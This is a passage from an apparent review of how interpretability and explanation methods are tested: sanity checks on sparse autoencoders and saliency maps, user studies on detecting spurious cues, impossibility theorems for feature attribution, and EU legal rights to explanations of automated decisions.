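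In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this logic to Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on several randomized versions. In some versions, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a stable meaning.

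They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder for "auto-interpretability". A large language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. It then uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new passages are the ones that activate the latent. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random versions were similar, while the control scored near chance.

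*SAEBench* (2025) ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B with tests that use known concepts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) did so on GPT-2 and also checked whether autoencoders with different random seeds find the same latents.

| Score | Does it separate trained from random models? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability | Poorly in larger models, better in small ones | Heap and colleagues |
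| Accuracy of the rebuilt activations | Often not | Heap and colleagues |
| Variety of tokens that activate a latent | Yes, especially in later layers | Heap and colleagues |
| Finding a known concept with a few latents | Yes | *SAEBench* |
| Removing a spurious correlation | Yes | *SAEBench* |
| Targeted changes to concept detectors | Random model scores higher | *SAEBench* |
| Same latents with different seeds | Yes | *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* |

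A random transformer can score well on auto-interpretability because it still treats different words differently. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and finding it requires no learned knowledge of weekdays. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t. H is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and about 2.08 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, while in random models it stayed low. High entropy alone does not prove that a latent is meaningful, though, since the control with unstable word vectors had high entropy too.

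The case for sparse autoencoders rests partly on the scores that do separate the trained model from the random one, but *SAEBench* warns that comparisons between models can mislead. A simple classifier that reads the model's activations without an autoencoder reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Some of the autoencoders' advantage on the trained model may therefore come from its better activations. Heap and colleagues also accept that an autoencoder may be describing a random network correctly if the network only preserves the structure of its input. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models.

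Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. On Gemma-2-2B, they froze one part of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. The frozen part was either the dictionary's directions or the part that decides when each latent is active. In a milder version, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

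The milder version came close to ordinary autoencoders, with auto-interpretability of 0.88 compared with 0.90, and 0.79 compared with 0.85 for the share of variance explained. The paper takes this as evidence that the usual scores cannot certify meaningful features. However, this baseline is far from random. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point r and still turn towards a useful direction t at right angles to it:

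d = 0.8r + 0.6t

Its cosine with t is then 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the milder version leaves plenty of room for learning.

Fixing the directions completely lowered the explained variance to 0.58 and lowered a score for editing facts in the model's output from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The fixed directions matched the trained autoencoder only in finding known concepts, where both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

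A test on artificial data gives stronger support to the paper's warning. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones each sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. The researchers call their findings a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

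### Measurements that change when the function does not

The opposite fault is a measurement that changes even when the network computes the same function. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) studies this fault in language models. One can rotate a model's internal vectors and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, without changing any output. This is a continuous counterpart to reordering the units of a hidden layer.

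Karasan tested parallel analysis, a method that estimates how many important directions of variation a set of vectors has. It shuffles the values of each coordinate separately, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and keeps the directions that vary more than those in the shuffled data. The expected covariance matrix of the shuffled vectors has the same diagonal as the original covariance matrix and zeros elsewhere.

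A rotation can change that diagonal, as a case with two coordinates shows:

| | Covariance matrix | Largest variance in any direction | Largest variance expected after shuffling | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | (3, 0), (0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| After a 45° rotation | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The largest variance is 3 in both cases, but the method keeps a direction only after the rotation. (The table ignores random variation from the shuffling.)

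Karasan applied 75 such transformations across five language models and three subject areas. The number of directions changed in a median of 79% of cases. The pipeline used these directions to decide whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. A median of 26% of those decisions also changed. Repeating the shuffling with a new random seed, without rotation, changed none of 1,200 decisions.

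A randomization test would not reveal that a measurement depends on arbitrary internal coordinates. New random parameters change both the function and the coordinates, so the measurement will change and appear to pass. Rotating the coordinates while keeping the function fixed does reveal the dependence. Karasan also tried scores that are mathematically unaffected by rotation, and they distinguished the two kinds of text about as well as the original scores.

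## Do these explanations help people find a faulty model?

An explanation can depend on a network's parameters and still be useless for debugging if nobody can tell from it that the network is faulty. To test this, researchers build a network with a known fault and check whether its explanations reflect the fault. Some then show the explanations to people and ask whether they would trust the network.

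### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues planted four faults: a misleading background, wrong labels, re-initialized weights and unfamiliar inputs.

To create the first fault, the researchers pasted every bird in a training set onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A small convolutional network trained on these pictures could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, so it had learned the spurious correlation between animal and background.

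The maps from 15 methods were compared with two ideal maps. One gives equal weight to every part of the background and none to the animal. The other is the method's own map for the empty background, with the animal's area set to zero.

| Method | SSIM with the uniform background | SSIM with the method's own background map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
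| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Random noise scores almost zero on this scale, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods do pick up the background. LIME and Guided Backpropagation had scores similar to the gradient's, even though Guided Backpropagation ignores the upper layers.

Judging by VarGrad's scores, the second comparison seems too easy. VarGrad's maps are probably close to zero nearly everywhere, so any two of them look alike. That would also explain its low score in the other column, because two flat patches with levels of 0.04 and 1 have an SSIM of only about 0.08.

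He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, trained a similar network on pictures of aeroplanes on coasts and cats in bedrooms. A version of integrated gradients that averages squared scores over noisy copies of the image had an SSIM of 0.81 with the true background, compared with 0.25 for ordinary integrated gradients. The ordinary method highlighted the aeroplane as well as the sky. That may have been correct, because the network followed the background for only about 65% of the pictures when the researchers swapped the backgrounds.

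He and colleagues also tested whether explanations reflect a network's growing reliance on a cue during training. They trained networks to give a particular answer whenever a small white square appeared in the corner. At several points during training, they measured how much of the square was among the top 10% of pixels in the explanation map, and correlated this with the probability the network gave to that answer. Integrated gradients did well in this and two related tests. LIME and Kernel SHAP did worst on the largest images. The square was 8 pixels wide in a 224-by-224 image, much smaller than a typical LIME segment, so LIME may have been unable to separate it from its surroundings.

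The second fault tested in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* was wrong training labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. For a picture with a false label, they compared the explanation map with one from a network that had learned the correct label for the same picture. The two maps were similar for all methods, with a structural similarity index (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps are unlikely to help anyone find labelling errors.

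But similar maps may often be correct here. The network got 93.2% of its training labels right. If that figure counts the false labels as right answers, the network could have failed to learn up to two thirds of them. When a network still classifies a picture of a dog correctly despite the label "bird", its map should look like that of a network that learned the right label.

Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction, were more promising for this fault. In a small trial with 50 mislabelled pictures, Adebayo and colleagues had to check an average of 11% of the ranked training set to find one. In a random order, they would have had to check about half.

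The third fault, simulated by cascading randomization of VGG-16, was an accidental loss of trained weights. Modified backpropagation methods barely respond to the upper layers, which separate the classes, so they would miss such a fault there.

The fourth was a mismatch between the network and its inputs, such as pictures of clothing given to a network trained to read digits. As with LIME, the maps looked more alike than the scores behind them. The gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.57 to 0.70 with those from the right network, but the rank correlation of the scores was almost exactly zero.

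### Would you sell this model?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The participants saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, each with the network's prediction and a map. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

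The model was a ResNet-50 trained on ten dog breeds. Participants saw the normal version, one with a random last layer, one trained on random labels, and one given breeds that weren't in its training data. In a fifth version, each breed had its own background in the training images, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. The table gives the median ratings for the normal version and the fifth version, with means in brackets.

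| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Background cue | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

Participants firmly rejected the other three faulty models, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong and rarely because of the maps. This was sensible, since a wrong prediction is better evidence of a fault than an odd-looking heat map.

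The test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so wrong answers could not reveal that the model relied on the background. Most participants said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. So people did use the maps when the predictions did not reveal the fault, although some still recommended the model.

With integrated gradients, the faulty model got a slightly higher mean rating than the normal one. In the earlier experiment, integrated gradients had the highest SSIM of all 15 methods with the uniform background. The two experiments used different networks and pictures, but the contrast suggests that a map can score well for highlighting a cue without making the cue obvious to a person.

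The study had no group that saw only the predictions, so some of the suspicion may have come from seeing several photographs of Chihuahuas against a blue sky. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that their participants could recognize when the model predicted the wrong breed. People who cannot judge the predictions might rely more on the maps.

### Suspected and unsuspected cues

The participants in the dog study had no particular reason to suspect the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) focused on this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays for estimating a child's stage of development, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class in each dataset.

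They checked that each network really relied on its cue. If j is the class with the cue, the "spurious score" of a network is

P(the network predicts j after we add the cue to x, given that it did not predict j before)

They called a network spurious if this probability was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They then used SSIM to make four comparisons:

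| Measure | First map | Compared with | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | Spurious network, image with cue | Ideal map of the cue | High |
| Cause for concern | Spurious network, image without cue | Normal network, same image | Low |
| False alarm | Normal network, image with cue | Spurious network, same image | Low |
| False alarm, ideal map | Normal network, image with cue | Ideal map of the cue | Low |

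The comparisons with the ideal map supply a control that the birds-and-dogs experiment lacked. If a map lights up the tag because the network relies on it, the map of a network that does not rely on the tag should look different. These are the results for the hospital tag:

| Method | Hands, spurious network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
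| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The gaps were small, particularly for dogs, where the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the network did not rely on it. For knees, the gaps were between 0.01 and 0.13. A highlighted tag would therefore give an auditor only weak evidence that the network depended on it.

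These numbers may exaggerate the problem. The ideal map is zero everywhere except at the tag, so any map with large dark areas will resemble it. A normal network may also respond slightly to a tag without changing its prediction, and a map could correctly show this.

The methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the cue was known, with an SSIM of only 0.13 to 0.35. If a map did highlight the background, a viewer still could not tell whether the reason was the blur, the colour or the objects in it.

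The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. For images without the tag, the SSIM between the two networks' maps was between 0.32 and 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. By the paper's rule of thumb, that is mostly weak similarity, so the maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still concluded that the methods do not reveal an unknown cue. They are probably right in practice, because an auditor usually has no normal network to compare with the suspect one.

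They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told only some participants about possible cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, influence functions, TCAV, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as a hospital tag, which the user defines with example images. The table gives the median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5.

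| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without an explanation, people who had not been warned about possible spurious cues rated the spurious model as highly as the normal one. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the spurious model's rating by one point, but only to a median of 3, which means the typical participant was undecided. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV explanations rejected the spurious model. With influence functions, people rated the two models the same.

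Confirming that a model relies on a suspected cue is much easier than finding an unsuspected one. To check whether a network relies on a tag, a user can take images with the tag, generate explanations for the class associated with it, and see whether they highlight the tag. TCAV also requires the user to think of testing the tag. Influence functions can lead to other training images with the tag, but only if the user starts from an image that has one.

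Someone without a suspicion first has to come across the cue. If a proportion p of the images contain it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen images does is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a cue appears in 1% of the images, a viewer who looks at 50 maps has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one map for an image that contains it. The viewer must then notice the cue and understand that it doesn't belong there.

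Someone who already suspects a tag can test it more directly, without an explanation method, by adding the tag to other images and counting how often the prediction changes. The researchers calculated the spurious score this way. A map is therefore most valuable when it suggests a cue that nobody had thought of, but participants did poorly at that task.

### Chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One had 10,675 images, some showing a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the other had 14,863 images, some showing pneumonia. They trained Inception v3 on each collection and ran the cascading randomization down to the lowest layer.

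They set an explicit pass mark for each method, which the 2018 experiments lacked. It was the average SSIM between the trained network's maps for 50 pairs of different X-rays. A method passed if randomizing the network changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient did. Each table cell gives the SSIM after full randomization, then the pass mark.

| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
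|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 / 0.239, fail | 0.173 / 0.200, pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 / 0.314, fail | 0.253 / 0.315, pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 / 0.239, fail | 0.230 / 0.212, fail |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.567 / 0.501, fail | 0.324 / 0.600, pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 / 0.631, fail | 0.723 / 0.646, fail |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 / 0.435, pass | 0.369 / 0.542, pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 / 0.359, pass | 0.234 / 0.299, pass |
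| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 / 0.627, pass | 0.494 / 0.564, pass |

On the pneumothorax images, Guided Backpropagation passed and the plain gradient failed, the opposite of what Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018. But Guided Backpropagation passed by only 0.004 and the gradient failed by only 0.011, margins much smaller than their standard deviations of 0.076 and 0.046. Guided Backpropagation also failed at every earlier stage and passed only when the lowest layer was randomized, which agrees with the corrected 2018 result that it depends on the lower layers.

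XRAI failed clearly on both collections. It adds up integrated gradients over segments of the image, so its maps, like LIME's, take their outlines from the image. The pass mark is also harder to meet for methods that copy the input, because both networks explain the same X-ray but the pass mark comes from pairs of different X-rays.

Arun and colleagues also tested how well the maps located the disease by comparing them with regions that experts had marked. Their score combines how much of the marked region a map covers with how much of the area it highlights is correct, and 1 is perfect. XRAI was the best method, with 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia, but networks trained to locate the disease scored 0.404 and 0.596.

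As a control, the researchers averaged the marked regions in the training and validation images to make a fixed map that doesn't depend on the patient or the network. It scored 0.142 and 0.465, and for pneumonia it did better than every method except XRAI. Integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation located pneumonia no better with a trained network than with a random one, and SmoothGrad did better with the random network. A map that covers the diseased area is therefore poor evidence that the network has found the disease.

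A poor location score does not prove that a map is wrong either. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax and which often lies outside the marked region. If a network relied on the tube, a faithful map would highlight it and get a lower score. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) has the same problem. A radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans, of which only 37 highlighted the right slice and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The maps located lesions poorly, but this does not show what the network was using. The paper also used the comparison to promote its own method.

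Another test compared maps from two Inception networks trained separately on the same X-rays. The average SSIM ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI on pneumothorax, and from 0.270 to 0.836 on pneumonia, although the networks were about equally accurate. The cause-for-concern measure's SSIM values of 0.32 to 0.42 between a normal and a spurious network may therefore be no lower than those between two normal networks.

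Doctors may not notice these weaknesses. Arun and colleagues cite one study in which eye specialists rated Guided Backpropagation highly, and another in which seeing the network's prediction helped clinicians but adding saliency maps brought no further improvement.

### Cases in which explanations exposed a cue

None of the participants in the two studies by Adebayo and colleagues saw LIME explanations. The best-known evidence that LIME can help people comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

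"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports an experiment with a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations.

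| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nobody had told the students about the snow, and 13 more of them identified it as a cue after seeing LIME's explanations. The conditions were favourable, though, because the snow was large and easy to name, and the two mistakes made it so noticeable that 12 students had already suspected it. There was also no comparison group that looked at the same pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have identified the snow without LIME.

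Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments with text are stronger evidence, because the researchers could check people's choices against new data. They compared the newsgroup classifier that had learned from message headers with one trained after removing many of the misleading words. The original classifier was more accurate on the newsgroup test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of websites about Christianity and atheism (57.3% against 69.0%).

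People recruited online, most with no knowledge of machine learning, compared explanations for two classifiers side by side and chose the one they thought would work better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. They were good at picking the better classifier, even though its test accuracy was lower. A simpler method, which deletes the most influential words one by one, also worked, but LIME worked better.

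The choice of examples mattered too. Ribeiro and colleagues developed a procedure that picks a small set V of documents to cover the words that are important across the whole dataset. If Wᵢⱼ is the score of word j in the explanation of document i, the importance of the word and the coverage of the set are

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ, summed over all words that appear in at least one explanation in V

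The procedure repeatedly adds the document that increases c(V) the most, so the examples are likely to include a word that affects many predictions, such as "Posting". Participants chose the better classifier more often with these examples than with random ones. However, random examples are also fairly likely to include a frequent word. "Posting" was in 22% of the training documents, so six random documents would include it about 77% of the time.

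In another experiment, people marked words in the explanations that they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers removed those words, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to others. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the classifiers did much better on the websites, even though the participants did not know that those websites existed.

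This kind of discovery is easier with text. "Posting" is a complete, readable word, and readers can see that it has nothing to do with atheism. A cue in an image may have no clear boundary. Adebayo and colleagues tried to isolate cues with standard segmentation algorithms, but succeeded with the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tested, and the algorithms were ineffective for stripes and blur. LIME would probably have similar difficulties, since it can only score the segments it is given.

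*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) found spurious correlations using SpRAy, a method that does not require the user to guess the cue. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. SpRAy produces an explanation map for each of a large number of images and groups the maps by similarity. If a network recognizes some members of a class by a particular cue, their maps may form a separate group. A person then looks at a few groups rather than thousands of individual maps.

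According to *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (2026), which recreates the analysis with newer tools, SpRAy exposed such correlations in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs. Nobody had planted them, so this was a real discovery, but with no known answer to check against, we can't tell how many other cues the method missed. Grouping should work best for cues that produce similar maps, such as a mark in the same corner of many pictures, and less well for cues that move around or cover the whole image.

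## What can an audit conclude from a local explanation?

An auditor uses a local explanation to choose between hypotheses about a model. Suppose the question is whether a network that reads chest X-rays relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the scan, and the map highlights the tag. How far this should change the auditor's mind depends on the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(map highlights the tag, if the network relies on it) / P(map highlights the tag, if it does not)

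odds of reliance after seeing the map = LR × odds before

Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% probability of reliance, or odds of 1 to 9. The table compares three methods using invented percentages.

| Method | Tag highlighted if the network relies on it | Tag highlighted if it does not | LR | Probability of reliance after a highlighted tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the parameters | 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% |
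| Depends on the parameters in an irrelevant way | 20% | 20% | 1 | 10% |
| Partly follows what the network uses | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |

The method in the top row fails the parameter randomization test, and its map leaves the auditor at 10%.

A method can pass the test and be equally useless. A method that used the parameters only to seed a random-number generator would give the same map every time for one network and an unrelated map for any other. It would pass perfectly, but the map would contain no information about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues were right that debugging requires sensitivity to the parameters, but sensitivity isn't sufficient, so a pass only removes one reason for distrust.

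The ratio also depends on the auditor's question. For Guided Backpropagation, it is close to 1 when the question is why a network chose "cat" over "dog", but it can be higher when the question is whether the network discards part of the image.

The audioLIME experiment gives a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio for LIME. The drums ranked first in more than 99% of explanations for the networks that relied on them. If four to six instruments were ranked at random, as in the untrained networks, the drums would come first in about a quarter to a sixth of explanations, so the ratio is about 4 to 6. But an auditor has to distinguish a network that relies on the cue from a trained network that doesn't, and the ratio for that comparison could be lower.

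Maps of the same network are not independent, so several of them add less evidence than independent maps would. Two independent maps, each with a likelihood ratio (LR) of 4, would raise the probability from 10% to 64%. But if the network has filters that respond to sharp white letters and never uses them for the diagnosis, all its maps may still highlight the tag.

### The impossibility theorems

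For some questions, even well-regarded methods can have an LR of 1. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined questions about what a model does close to one input. Would the output rise or fall if a feature increased slightly? Does the output depend on the feature at all? Someone who has been refused a loan needs an answer to the former, and the hospital tag is an example of the latter. The proof applies to any method with two properties:

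- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. For a model that is such a sum, the two properties leave no freedom. With a single baseline x̄, the score of feature j has to be

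Eⱼ(f, x) = fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x̄ⱼ)

This compares the input with the baseline and ignores everything in between and the function's slope at the input. The table shows four models with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Each model is a straight line between the listed points, and its last segment continues beyond 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at ½ | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of a small increase above 1 |
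|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Output rises |

Inferring from a score of 1 that more of the feature raises the output is correct for A but wrong for B and C. D scores 0 even though its output is very sensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that made this kind of inference, reading Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

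Under the general theorem, for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model with both, provided two assumptions hold. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the auditor asks about, and the class of models must be flexible enough for a model's behaviour to change between the neighbourhood and that part of the baseline, as ReLU networks are. Linear models lack this flexibility, and their scores give the right answer.

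It follows that no rule for reading the scores can beat chance on every model. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models that depend on the feature, that the rule detects the dependence. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that don't, that it correctly reports none. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip, which ignores the model, already achieves ½ for each.

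This is a worst-case result, which is the main reason to question its practical importance. It guarantees that the rule fails for some network, but training may rarely produce networks like C. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages. For the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they report that the score at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

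The stated condition on the baseline isn't quite enough for this. With n = 2 and a baseline of −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the signs differ in 31% of cases. A baseline that is always 0.8 also meets the condition, but the signs differ in only 2% of cases. The score then compares two nearby points, so it is a reasonable guide to the slope.

Their experiments used networks trained on five numerical datasets and three datasets of small images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance almost everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the numerical data. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

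The poor result for LIME on images is weak evidence about LIME as people normally use it. The experiment treated every pixel as a feature and fitted the linear model to only 100 noisy copies of the image, though even an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME either, because LIME's scores need not add up to a particular total. But the usual version, which scores segments, also has the weakness shown in the table. It compares a segment with its replacement, so A, B and C would all get the same score.

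None of the four models above has more than one bend, so they don't fit the objection in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) that it is unsurprising when simple scores fail on highly non-linear models. *Sum-of-Parts* also has its own impossibility result, in which scores for single features fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead.

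Parameter insensitivity is a different fault from the limit the theorem describes. A method that ignores the parameters gives every network the same map. Integrated gradients gives different networks different scores, and its signed scores pass the randomization test, but networks that differ on the point in question can still receive the same score. Choosing another method may fix insensitivity, but to avoid the theorem's limit, the auditor has to change the question or answer it without the scores.

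### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs. For a single feature, the auditor picks n random values within a range δ and reports a dependence if any of them shifts the output enough. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and ε is the smallest change that matters. The test then raises no false alarms and detects a real dependence with probability

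1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features may matter together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features need roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity of just over 90%. This is consistent with a 0.4¹⁰ chance of success per query, and by the same calculation 20 features would need about 200 million queries. The auditor also has to know L, which is hard to determine for a large network.

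A hospital tag may cover hundreds of pixels, so random changes would not work. But an auditor who suspects the tag can remove it, which takes one query per image.

A model's dependence on a feature may be harmless. Suppose x₁ is the brightness of a lesion plus the exposure of the scan, and x₂ is the exposure alone. The model x₁ − x₂ uses x₂ to remove the effect of exposure, even though x₂ is unrelated to the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient among the methods that give such variables a nonzero score. These scores describe the model correctly, but an auditor could still mistake a sensible correction for a spurious correlation.

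A finding may also not hold after the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of features can be both faithful and stable when the features are strongly correlated. It reports that the feature with the highest SHAP value changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. An audit therefore applies to the version that the auditor tested.

### What the law asks for

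EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

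The facts of the case resemble the problem with explanations that do not depend on the model. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it sent implied that her credit was very good. The assessment behind the refusal had reached the opposite result. If the Austrian court confirms this mismatch, the company has to explain it.

The Court of Justice also ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach. SHAP values alone cannot provide this information, since models A, B and C give three different answers with the same score.

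If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

The EU AI Act adds a second right. *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR comes first for many fully automated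 decisions.

In late 2026 it is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is not postponed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates. One reading is that the right already exists because Annex III lists the systems. Another is that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

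Older systems may stay outside the Act for longer. Under the July 2026 amendment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if a high-risk system is already on the market before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Separate rules cover systems meant for public authorities.

An explanation that does not depend on the model is very unlikely to satisfy the GDPR. The Court has not ruled on any particular explanation method, but its wording calls for a description of the procedure actually applied, and a map that would be the same for random parameters cannot provide one. Article 86 of the AI Act leaves more room, because a bank could explain the system's role without any local explanation, for instance by saying that a loan officer treated its score as one factor among several. But if the bank also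 claims that certain facts about the applicant were decisive, it needs a method that depends on the model.

### What access an auditor needs

Black-box access means that the auditor can send inputs to a system and see the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much. Auditors can then choose their own inputs, and the results show how the system really behaves. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit needs more. The two positions are compatible, and explanation methods illustrate both:

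| Task | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Change an input and compare the outputs | Queries |
| Run LIME or Kernel SHAP | Queries, preferably with class scores |
| Compute integrated gradients or Grad-CAM | The network's internals |
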